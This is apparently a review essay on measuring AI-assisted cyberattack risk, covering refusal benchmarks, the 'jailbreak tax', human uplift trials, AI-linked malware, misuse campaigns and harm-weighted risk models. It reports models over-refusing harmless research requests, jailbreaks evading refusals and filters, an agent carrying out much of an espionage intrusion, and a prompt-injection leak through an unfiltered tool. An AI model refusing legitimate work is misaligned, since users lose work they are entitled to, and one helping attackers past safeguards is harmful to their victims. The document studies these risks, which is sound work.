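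*RefusalBench* also argues that refusal rates misrank models, but its standard is how well a model tells risky requests from harmless ones. It scores each model by subtracting its refusal rate on harmless requests from its refusal rate on higher-risk ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 78.7 percentage points (81.7% minus 3.0%), although it ranked only seventh by overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 had the highest overall refusal rate (94.6%) but scored just 3.8 points. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, the overall refusal rate rose by 16 points. Both models refused every higher-risk request, but the refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6%.

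These comparisons are more informative about over-refusal than about functional harm. Kimi K2.6 was a poor assistant for biologists, but it fully answered only 3.0% of the higher-risk requests, compared with 16.2% for Grok 4.20. Kimi might well rank as the safer of the two if they were judged on harm alone.

The score also depends on which requests count as risky. Even the higher-risk requests in the main set read like legitimate research, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17.0% of them. It refused 96.0% of a separate group of 15 plainly harmful requests.

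### Whether getting past a refusal spoils the answer

If jailbreaks ruined a model's answers, a high refusal rate would offer some protection even against attackers who used them to get around refusals. Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT results suggested that many jailbreaks do ruin answers, but that finding relied on an AI judge's ratings of the harmful answers. Jailbreaks also lowered scores on ordinary exam questions, which have known answers, but models would have answered those questions without a jailbreak.

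Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both difficulties. They took harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, got models to treat them as forbidden, and then applied eight published jailbreaks. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ normal accuracy

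The jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered, so failing to get an answer does not raise a jailbreak's tax. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right and a jailbreak reduces this to 45%, the tax is 50%, because the model has lost half of its normal accuracy.

The most damaging jailbreak reduced a model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while others had almost no effect on accuracy. How often a jailbreak got past the refusals had no clear connection with how much accuracy the model lost. An attack success rate that counts any answer as a success would therefore not distinguish a jailbreak that leaves the model nearly useless from one that leaves its abilities intact.

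Nikolić and colleagues also found that jailbreaking reduced accuracy no less in larger models, at least among the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Newer evidence contradicts this. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

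Most of that 7.7% came from one set of questions, on which Opus 4.6 fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four sets, it lost an average of about 3.5%. Reasoning effort mattered as well as the model, because at its ordinary effort setting Opus 4.6 lost about 11%, about the same as Opus 4.5.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker might. Most of their jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had been attacking real products, whereas Nikolić and colleagues used published academic methods. Opus 4.6 is also far more capable than any version of Llama 3.1, so the jailbreak tax may only start to shrink above a certain level of ability.

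Jailbreaks reduce the stronger model's performance less, which makes refusal rates even less informative about what a determined attacker could get. On the questions that required the most reasoning, Haiku 4.5 scored 64.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 92.4% without jailbreaks, a gap of 28 points. With jailbreaks, their average scores were 39.1% and 87.3%, a gap of 48 points. Two such models could refuse equally often and be equally easy to jailbreak, yet the stronger one would give the attacker far better answers. On all five sets, jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

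Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current filters, which is a reason not to draw strong conclusions from the average. But the strongest one evaded the filter in 92–100% of tests and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax in safety cases.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance much more when it works as an agent. In a preliminary test, Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training 30 open-ended biology research tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, with reductions ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. On the multiple-choice questions, the same model's score fell by 8–15%. The researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and they warn that a more skilled attacker might lose less performance.

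None of these experiments involved code. Writing malware is more like the agent tasks than like a multiple-choice test, because it takes many steps and an early mistake can spoil the result, which suggests a substantial tax. But a coding agent can run its program and find its own mistakes, which might recover much of the loss. Until someone measures the tax on programming tasks, neither the 7.7% nor the 40% is a safe guide to its size.

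### When a refusal rate is informative

A very high refusal rate is informative because a model that refuses nearly every request can do little harm, however capable it is. A rate like GPT-5.2's 42% is consistent with a wide range of harm. GPT-5's results show that even a very high rate doesn't guarantee low harm once someone rewords the requests.

Refusal rates are also informative when ability is the same. The audit contains a good test of this, because Quan and colleagues added safeguards to three of their models. A filter blocks requests before they reach the model, so it changes how many requests get an answer without changing what the model can do. In the table, "refused" includes requests that a filter blocked, and each cell gives the refusal rate followed by the functional rate.

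| Safeguard | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 6.7% / 50.7% | 2.7% / 43.3% | 0.2% / 6.3% |
| ShieldGemma, a general filter | 28.2% / 40.3% | 25.2% / 32.6% | 24.7% / 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, a general filter | 85.1% / 7.4% | 84.2% / 6.8% | 84.2% / 0.2% |
| BioSafe-Guard, a specialised filter | 98.9% / 0.5% | 98.9% / 0.5% | 98.9% / 0.0% |

Each model produced less functional output when it refused more often, but models with similar refusal rates could produce very different amounts. At a refusal rate of about 25%, GPT-OSS-120B produced functional output for 32.6% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B for 5.7%.

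Even within a single model, refusal rates can understate a safeguard's effect. When Quan and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a general safety instruction instead of a filter, its refusal rate rose by only 6 points, to 12.5%, but its functional rate fell by 23 points, to 28.1%, mostly because the answers it did give were worse.

Successive versions of a model are a harder case, because developers usually improve the model's ability at the same time as its refusals. In a hypothetical example, the old version refuses 40% of requests and 30% of its answers work, while the new version refuses 60% and 45% of its answers work. Both produce working output for 18% of requests, so the extra refusals only cancel out the extra ability. The new version would still look like a clear improvement on a fixed refusal test.

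Young and Moody argue that coding models should refuse more readily than general chat assistants, because complying once can produce a finished weapon. The evidence on ability suggests that this matters most for models that can finish one. If a model refuses almost nothing, any apparent safety comes from a lack of ability or from safeguards outside the model, and its refusal rate doesn't indicate how much harm it can do.

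## What the code adds for an attacker

A working program can add little to the damage if the attacker could have downloaded or written a similar one, or if the target's defences stop it. Refusal rates and runnable rates don't measure this. JAWS-Bench reused many of RMCBench's requests, which drew on malicious code from GitHub, so an attacker could often have found something close to the agents' programs there.

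Malicious code is also hard to withdraw once it is public. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 exposed consoles for ARTEX, an AI hacking framework, and that 7,596 of them first appeared after the framework was removed from GitHub. The researchers counted consoles by internet address, so there may be fewer users than consoles, and some of those users may be researchers. Even so, a model's refusal to write a similar framework does little to stop someone who already has a copy of ARTEX.

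### Familiar techniques in more hands

Unoriginal code can still give uplift, because uplift also depends on who can use a technique, how fast and against how many targets. Suppose 100 skilled attackers each carry out ten attacks a year. A model that enabled 1,000 unskilled people to carry out one attack each a year with known techniques would double the number of attacks, even if it taught the skilled attackers nothing. Original code may give no uplift if the attacker could have broken in just as easily with an old exploit.

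Sperisen and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, write that unskilled attackers used to depend on code prepared by better programmers, even to exploit known flaws. They report that the coding agent Claude Code can now write and run such code for them on demand. Research from around the time of the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 is consistent with this. According to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), AI was increasing the speed and scale of cyber activity without replacing the attack methods defenders already faced.

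### Measuring uplift with people

In an uplift trial, people stand in for attackers, and researchers compare how far they get with and without an AI model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better or worse at hacking than those who don't. The simplest result is

uplift = share who succeed with AI − share who succeed without it

Researchers may also compare how long people take, or how many steps they complete, with and without AI. The result depends on what the people without AI are allowed to use instead. Real attackers can search the web, so a comparison with search engines is closer to marginal risk than a comparison with no help. A June 2023 experiment, part of DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), gave participants in cyber war games either ChatGPT or search engines and other existing online resources.

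*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 405B with 62 Meta employees who volunteered. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour with Llama on a different challenge of similar difficulty. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed, from scanning the network to gaining greater privileges on the target machine.

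The non-experts completed 22% more phases with Llama and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with it and saved less than two minutes per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished every phase of either challenge.

The trial is only weak evidence that Llama gave no uplift, because success varied so much between people that it could detect only large effects. Everyone also used Llama second, so practice from the first hour could have inflated its apparent benefit, or time pressure could have reduced it if some sessions ran into the volunteers' other meetings.

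RAND ran a larger trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The challenges formed three chains, each representing a complete attack. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with more technical skill.

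Most of the trial's uplift estimates were not statistically significant. With about 78 people in each group and a completion rate near 50%, a difference would have to exceed roughly 16 percentage points to be significant, and more within a single skill level. The trial could easily have missed an uplift of ten points, which would matter a lot if thousands of would-be attackers had the same access.

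Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI gave novices some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These speed figures cover only the people who finished, and AI may have changed who finished, so they are less reliable than the completion rates.

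In the trial, half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups, which made them less efficient. Many of the initial refusals seem to have caused only a delay, but a refusal test would count each one in the model's favour.

These results were soon outdated. Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from plain instructions that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. A person had to step in only when a process hung.

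This test used an agent without human participants. Both the models and the way of using them had changed since the trial, so the test doesn't show which change made the difference. But a novice who could install Claude Code could presumably now finish challenges that almost everyone had failed a few months earlier. The challenges had no active defenders, so the uplift against a well-guarded network may be smaller.

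### A trial with coding agents

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger uplift when people worked with an agent. They matched 40 participants in pairs, mainly by experience of penetration testing, which is authorised hacking to find a network's weaknesses. One randomly chosen member of each pair could use Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, while the other could use no language model. Each participant had eight hours to attack a separate copy of the same network. The researchers also ran the agent once by itself.

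A "finding" in the table is a distinct weakness that the participant demonstrated, and the score gives more points to severe findings.

| Result | With AI | Without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 | 76 |
| Reached internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and a higher score. Experts rejected 26% of the findings from participants with AI and 19% of those from participants without it, so counting unchecked findings would have slightly overstated the uplift.

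The agent alone found more weaknesses than the average participant using AI, but never got beyond the outer part of the network. It kept working on one application that gave it no way further in. One participant whose agent had stalled on the same application redirected it to another, and from there the agent got into the internal network. Tests that run a model without a person, as most of the functional-harm tests do, may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve with the model.

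The trial also shows how AI can help more people gain access without making their methods much more novel. Of the 13 AI-assisted participants who reached internal machines, 12 got in through the same application. Two participants without AI got in through a gateway that only one AI-assisted participant tried, and that attempt failed.

Yu and colleagues chose the DeepSeek model partly because it could support authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions. A model that refused more often might have provided less uplift. The trial also covered only one network and one combination of agent and model.

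It is unclear whether novices or experts gain more from AI. RAND's trial suggested that novices do, but IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports the opposite from a hacking contest in which 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents. Experienced teams became more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The contest was not randomised, so the teams with AI may have differed in other ways. Poor prompting may be one reason for the result, since *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. Novices may gain most on tasks that AI can nearly finish by itself, and the number of such tasks grows as models improve.

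### AI-linked malware in the field

Trials measure what people can do on a test network. Security companies also see some of what attackers do with AI in practice. The most reassuring figures come from *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI and found that only 12 (3%) had appeared on customers' machines that ran the company's protection software. The company's products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer.

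The samples came from the company's own analysis service, the malware database VirusTotal and published research. Unit 42 deliberately included samples with almost any link to AI, even a conventional cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename. Many other samples were researchers' demonstrations or copies that security teams had uploaded to test their own defences. Much of the collection had never been used in an attempted attack, so the 3% is a poor estimate of how often attackers succeed with AI-written malware. Unit 42 also gives no comparison with ordinary malware, and many ordinary samples may never reach one particular company's customers either.

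Sample counts also don't show how far each sample spread. One of the 12, a fake recipe application, appeared at more than 50 organisations. Most of the others were versions of a single ransomware family, FunkSec. Unit 42 mentions seven versions in its text but lists eight files, and the total of 12 requires eight. The developer compiled the seven within six days, which Unit 42 takes as a sign of AI assistance. By contrast, another of the 12 was included only because it had arrived alongside AI-themed lures.

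One company's records leave out every machine that doesn't run its software, and those machines may be less well protected. Unit 42 also searched for exact copies of known files, so it would have missed a program that a model wrote for a single victim and that nobody submitted for analysis. An attack in which an agent only runs commands may leave no malware file to find. The records from customers' machines cover only December 2024 to June 2025 and end more than a year before the report came out.

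Arctic Wolf, another security company, searched malware repositories for code that looked AI-written, using rules that matched features such as emoji or tutorial-style comments. It found 22,331 files between February 2025 and February 2026. Signature-based antivirus products, which recognise known malware, detected nothing in 39% of the files when the company collected them.

Arctic Wolf interprets this as a sign that much of the malware was new or designed to avoid detection. But some of the undetected files may have been broken or even harmless. The company analysed only 92 files by hand, chosen for variety and unusual features, so they can't be used to estimate what share of the whole collection worked. Some files crashed before doing anything malicious because they tried to load a Windows hacking program as though it were a Python library.

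Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to known targeted attacks, known threat actors or financially motivated criminal groups. It attributed most of the rest to unknown or less skilled people. But a file with no known author may still have had victims, and skilled groups may remove the emoji and comments that the rules detect.

The 39% and Unit 42's 3% are compatible, because malware can evade signatures without reaching a victim or getting past other defences. In Arctic Wolf's laboratory tests, the company's own software blocked most samples before they could run. Both companies report that AI-written malware can still be detected by its behaviour, though both sell products that do this.

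An intrusion on 3 June 2026 shows how modest the benefit of AI-written code can be to an attacker. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes an AI-written script that the security company Huntress recovered and rebuilt. The attacker logged in with stolen credentials, ran the script to list the network's users, computers and groups, and then copied data out with legitimate cloud tools. These steps were all familiar, but the script was a one-off, so antivirus software had no signature for it. The script's title included the words "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that earlier versions had failed and the attacker had kept trying.

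A refusal test might well miss this sort of help. Network administrators have ordinary reasons to list users and computers, so a model could write such a script without any sign that the request was malicious.

### Documented misuse campaigns

AI companies can see requests that leave no trace on a victim's machine. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network.

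The researchers gave each account a risk score that combined the attacker's intent and skill, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the figures may not represent misuse in general. The score also counts potential impact, so the 56% may include accounts that harmed nobody.

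The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025 was the one attacker to receive the maximum score of 100. According to Guru and colleagues, the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It connected Claude Code to open-source penetration-testing tools, and Claude scanned networks, exploited a flaw in a web server, collected login credentials and used them to reach other machines. People chose the overall direction and controlled the final theft of data.

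The group used 30 catalogued attack techniques, and dozens of medium-risk attackers each used about as many. The group stood out because Claude carried out so much of the operation without waiting for instructions. A measure of novelty would have scored this campaign low because it relied on public tools and known techniques. Tests that ran each piece of code separately would also have missed much of the uplift, which came from Claude's decisions about what to do next.

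*Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that Cisco's Talos security team collected from attackers' computers. Most of the attackers got models to comply without sophisticated methods. After one model refused, an attacker switched to another without such restrictions, which completed the task. What an attacker could obtain elsewhere therefore includes help from other models as well as existing code, and one model's refusal may prevent little if a willing model of similar ability is available.

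In the Talos logs, novices built malicious tools that worked but did little, while advanced users built sophisticated ones. The logs may over-represent careless attackers, since the team could collect only what attackers had left behind. Unskilled attackers can still do serious damage. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that one breached 14 companies with the help of coding agents, despite making serious mistakes.

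In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving beyond basic prompting to frameworks in which several AI agents work autonomously. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that one such framework exploited flaws without human input. Fixes for those flaws already existed, so the framework threatened only systems whose owners had not installed them. The exploits may have added little that was new, but automation gives owners less time to update. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a separate study that also found criminals using agents to carry out attack campaigns.

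### Whether samples lag behind capability

Most of the malicious code that models have supplied may have been harmless in practice. Unit 42's 12 samples out of 405 and the crashing scripts in Arctic Wolf's collection fit this view. If it is right, AI-linked malware from 2026 should also seldom reach customers' machines, existing defences should continue to stop it, and investigators of serious intrusions should rarely find that AI made much difference.

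Alternatively, the samples may lag behind what models can do. The most successful uses may also be the least visible, because a careful attacker deletes files and an agent can do much of its work with ordinary commands. If so, sample collections should keep looking unimpressive while investigations and AI companies' records turn up more serious cases. Uplift trials should also find larger effects as models improve.

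Unit 42's and Arctic Wolf's figures do little to settle the question, because one would expect the collected samples to look weak either way. The other evidence mostly suggests a lag. Trials found no clear uplift from Llama in 2024 and little from chatbots in 2025, but a large uplift from a coding agent in 2026. This trend is less certain because the trials used different people and tasks, though RAND's re-test kept the tasks the same. The espionage campaign and the breaches at 14 companies also show that AI-assisted attacks can succeed against real targets.

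The age of the samples matters because the models have improved quickly. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of cybersecurity task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes human experts. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% success rate on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would have grown about fourteenfold between June 2025, when Unit 42's records from customers' machines end, and December 2026.

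AISI cautions that the trend is not a prediction and that its tests cover a narrow set of tasks. But *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models have since compromised the institute's hardest simulated network.

Greater capability doesn't necessarily mean more malware. Arctic Wolf's monthly count, which is incomplete, peaked at 2,454 files in August 2025 and was 1,321 in February 2026. The company reports a surge after the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, but its data start in February, so there is no earlier period for comparison. Treating every missing sample as a hidden success would also be a mistake, because then no evidence could count against the lag.

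Most AI-written malware from 2025 probably did little harm. But if a few campaigns cause most of the damage, the typical file is not a good measure of risk, and one espionage operation can matter more than thousands of scripts that crash. Unit 42 could test whether most AI-written malware does little harm by repeating its search on records from 2026 and comparing the results with a matched set of ordinary malware. To find out how often AI helped in successful attacks, investigators would have to start with a representative set of intrusions, including those that left no malware file, and check each for AI use.

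## Published ways of weighting outputs by harm

A few attacks can do most of the damage, so a count of harmful outputs should weight each one by how much damage it could do. Most papers still don't use such harm-weighted measures. Of the 76 papers on red teaming that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate and 21 reported a harm score.

The published methods range from grading a single response to estimating annual losses in dollars. Methods that come closer to measuring actual damage depend more on judgement.

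### Grading the severity of a response

In MalwareBench, Li and colleagues grade code on four levels of completeness. These levels don't account for how much harm the code could do, so polished adware would score higher than ransomware with a bug in it.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades an agent's actions on a seven-level scale, based on whether they can be undone, reach another party or give the agent greater privileges. The paper tests four models and two defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. With one defence, the attack success rate was zero, but the agent could still leak information to another party through a tool the defence did not filter.

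*Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) combines several AI judges' verdicts into one score. A harmful answer counts more against the model if the judges rate it as severe, if they agree with each other and if it carries no disclaimer. The disclaimer weight would suit code badly, because ransomware does the same damage with or without a disclaimer. Weighting by agreement also mixes up how bad an output is with how sure the judges are.

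*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately reports how often each model did not comply and how severe its output was when it did. The paper tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological requests, with a small cybersecurity pilot on three. It argues that severity alone doesn't measure risk, because severity is scored only on requests the model answered. Models that resisted persistent attackers better did not give less usable answers when they complied.

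Jin and colleagues choose not to combine their measurements into a single risk score. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise recommends reporting compliance, severity and the cost of the attack separately, because a combined figure can hide what each contributes.

Severity grades also include the AI judge's errors. In *FUSE*, three experts agreed closely with each other, but the judge rated harm 18.4 points higher than they did on a 100-point scale. Its ranking of the responses was closer to theirs, with a correlation of 0.63. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure absolute risk.

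Of these methods, those that cover cyberattacks weight the steps of an attack or its expected losses. None of the methods grades malicious programs by the damage they would do, and there still seems to be no published test that does.

### What a model saves the attacker

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, examine where AI reduces the time, money or skill an attack takes. They argue that the main danger is a collapse in these requirements for steps that used to be demanding. Their approach follows the way economists measure inflation, by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods, but uses a basket of typical cyberattacks.

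The framework has four stages:

1. Choose the basket. The researchers drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data, and settled on seven kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and denial of service.
2. Divide each attack into phases, from reconnaissance to the final objective, and find the bottlenecks, the phases that cost attackers most.
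3. Choose tests of whether a model could make those phases cheaper.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a "cost differential score".

To check the bottlenecks, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what a Google expert of median skill would need to repeat 13 major attacks, such as WannaCry and SolarWinds, without AI. The researchers converted working days into money using a salary of $500,000, and called any phase that took at least 10% of an attack's resources a bottleneck. Weaponization, which includes preparing the malware, took 36% of the resources on average and was a bottleneck in nine of the attacks. Reconnaissance took 19%, and installing the malware took 3%. On these figures, a model that helps write the malware could save an attacker far more than one that helps install it.

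Rodriguez and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished hacking challenges, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 30% on malware development and 6.25% on exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. The model is long out of date, so the method is now more interesting than the result.

The published output consists of success rates and a chart of where costs might fall. It gives no figure for the cost differential score and no estimate of victims' losses. The choice of attacks and the experts' cost estimates both depend on judgement. Converting a success rate into a saving also requires judgement, because a model that solves 30% of malware challenges does not necessarily make malware 30% cheaper.

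### From benchmark scores to annual losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go all the way to dollars. Their report for the research organisation SaferAI models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model uses the same formula:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

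Their fullest example concerns ransomware groups of about ten people who attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. The groups break in through a flaw in internet-facing software, steal data and then encrypt the firm's files. The researchers first estimate the damage without AI.

They start from about 700 criminal affiliates of ransomware operators and assume that 200 of these are groups of the right size. They then assume that 40% of those groups attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten.

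They estimate the number of attempts per year in three ways. A group's working time would allow about 150, past successes imply 350, and the income a group needs to keep going implies 400. They choose 200, giving most weight to working time.

To find the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The attacker has a 60% chance of breaking in, then a 50% chance of running malicious code, then a 70% chance of gaining greater privileges, and so on. All nine uncertain steps have to succeed, so they multiply the probabilities, which gives a 6.4% chance of success.

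The damage is the ransom plus the cost of recovery. About 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000, so the ransom averages $165,000 across all victims.

| Input, without AI | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of success | – | 6.4% | – |
| Ransom, averaged over all victims | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
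| Recovery cost | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

With damage rounded to $0.8 million per success, the calculation is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

Murray and colleagues then estimate how AI changes each input, using two benchmarks as indicators of a model's ability. Cybench has 40 exercises in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities. Experts estimate each input for attackers who have a model that can solve tasks up to a given difficulty, and they give a range and a level of confidence for each estimate. A simulation draws repeatedly from those ranges to produce a distribution of annual damage.

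Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for the ransomware example, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Because this took so much work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates for the other eight scenarios, playing five different security specialists. One human expert then checked them for implausible values.

Claude also made estimates for the ransomware example. With AI at the level of the best systems of October 2025, these gave a most likely loss of $103 million a year and a range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With AI able to solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks, the most likely loss was $196 million and the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

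The $103 million figure is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the earlier $102 million comes from multiplying single best guesses, so their closeness is not evidence that AI adds almost nothing to the risk. When the researchers compared averages from the same kind of simulation, AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The human experts expected much larger increases in ransomware damage than Claude did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

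In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Claude attributed this to current tools misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down. But Murray and colleagues point out that Claude also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a few very large losses. Part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from the method.

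Murray and colleagues assume in their models that attackers can use everything the AI can do, so a refusal rate does not enter the calculation. They say one could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, but they left this out because jailbreaks still work on the most advanced AI models.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) counts this work among the few publications that form the basis of the field. A later paper, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), uses a similar structure. For each way of causing harm, it multiplies the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the same product without AI. Its central calculations allow AI to change the number of attacks and the chance of success but hold the harm per success fixed.

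*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research organisation GovAI, divides risk into attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage. In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters considered a scenario in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers write elite exploits. Under this scenario, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total annual damage from worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

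### Adding the effort of getting past safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) models the part that SaferAI leaves out. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one is for an imaginary developer whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm.

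The developer pays a red team to get the model to fulfil a representative set of harmful requests, and records how long this takes. Each response gets a score from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. If a jailbreak makes the response less helpful, the score is lower, so the evaluation accounts for this loss, known as the jailbreak tax. The developer also adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans to the recorded time.

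Experts on the threat then estimate how many attempts people make each year (a), the damage from each success (D), how long attackers are willing to spend, and their chance of success after a given time without AI. Using tests of the model's abilities, they also estimate the chance of success with an unprotected model and how many requests an attacker would make per day (Q). The risk in each case is

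risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after time t and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk with no model. (The paper's formula for the risk with no model uses the unprotected model's success curve, which looks like a misprint, because the paper defines a separate curve for that case.)

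Safeguards enter through one equation:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests and E(r) is the time needed to get past the safeguards for all of them. Suppose that an attacker with an unprotected model would have a 20% chance of success after 30 days, and that evading the safeguards for the same requests would take another 60. With safeguards, the attacker would reach 20% only after 90 days, and many attackers would have given up by then. (These numbers are invented.)

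In this risk model, a refusal reduces risk only by delaying the attacker. An AI model that refuses 95% of plain requests but complies after a minute's rewording would get little credit for its refusals. This seems right, because many refusals in RAND's trial apparently only delayed the participants.

The developer keeps testing after release and corrects any problem within a month. To check whether that is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden discovery of a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. With their sample inputs, risk took three months to pass the limit.

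The paper describes its approach as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and says that some of its six assumptions are false but can be made conservative. One assumption is that AI affects risk only through the time an attacker needs, and another is that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.

The approach is hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm. This is a significant limit for code because a single answer can contain a complete program. When there are many routes to harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing malware tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. A red team that can't get help with those probably can't get it with the others.

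### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that the weights are subjective, and the estimates from SaferAI's experts give some grounds for concern. One expert estimated a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently ignoring the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. Guru and colleagues found that neither technical sophistication nor the number of techniques an attacker used reliably indicated risk, which is a reason not to use sophistication as the weight, even though it may seem more objective.

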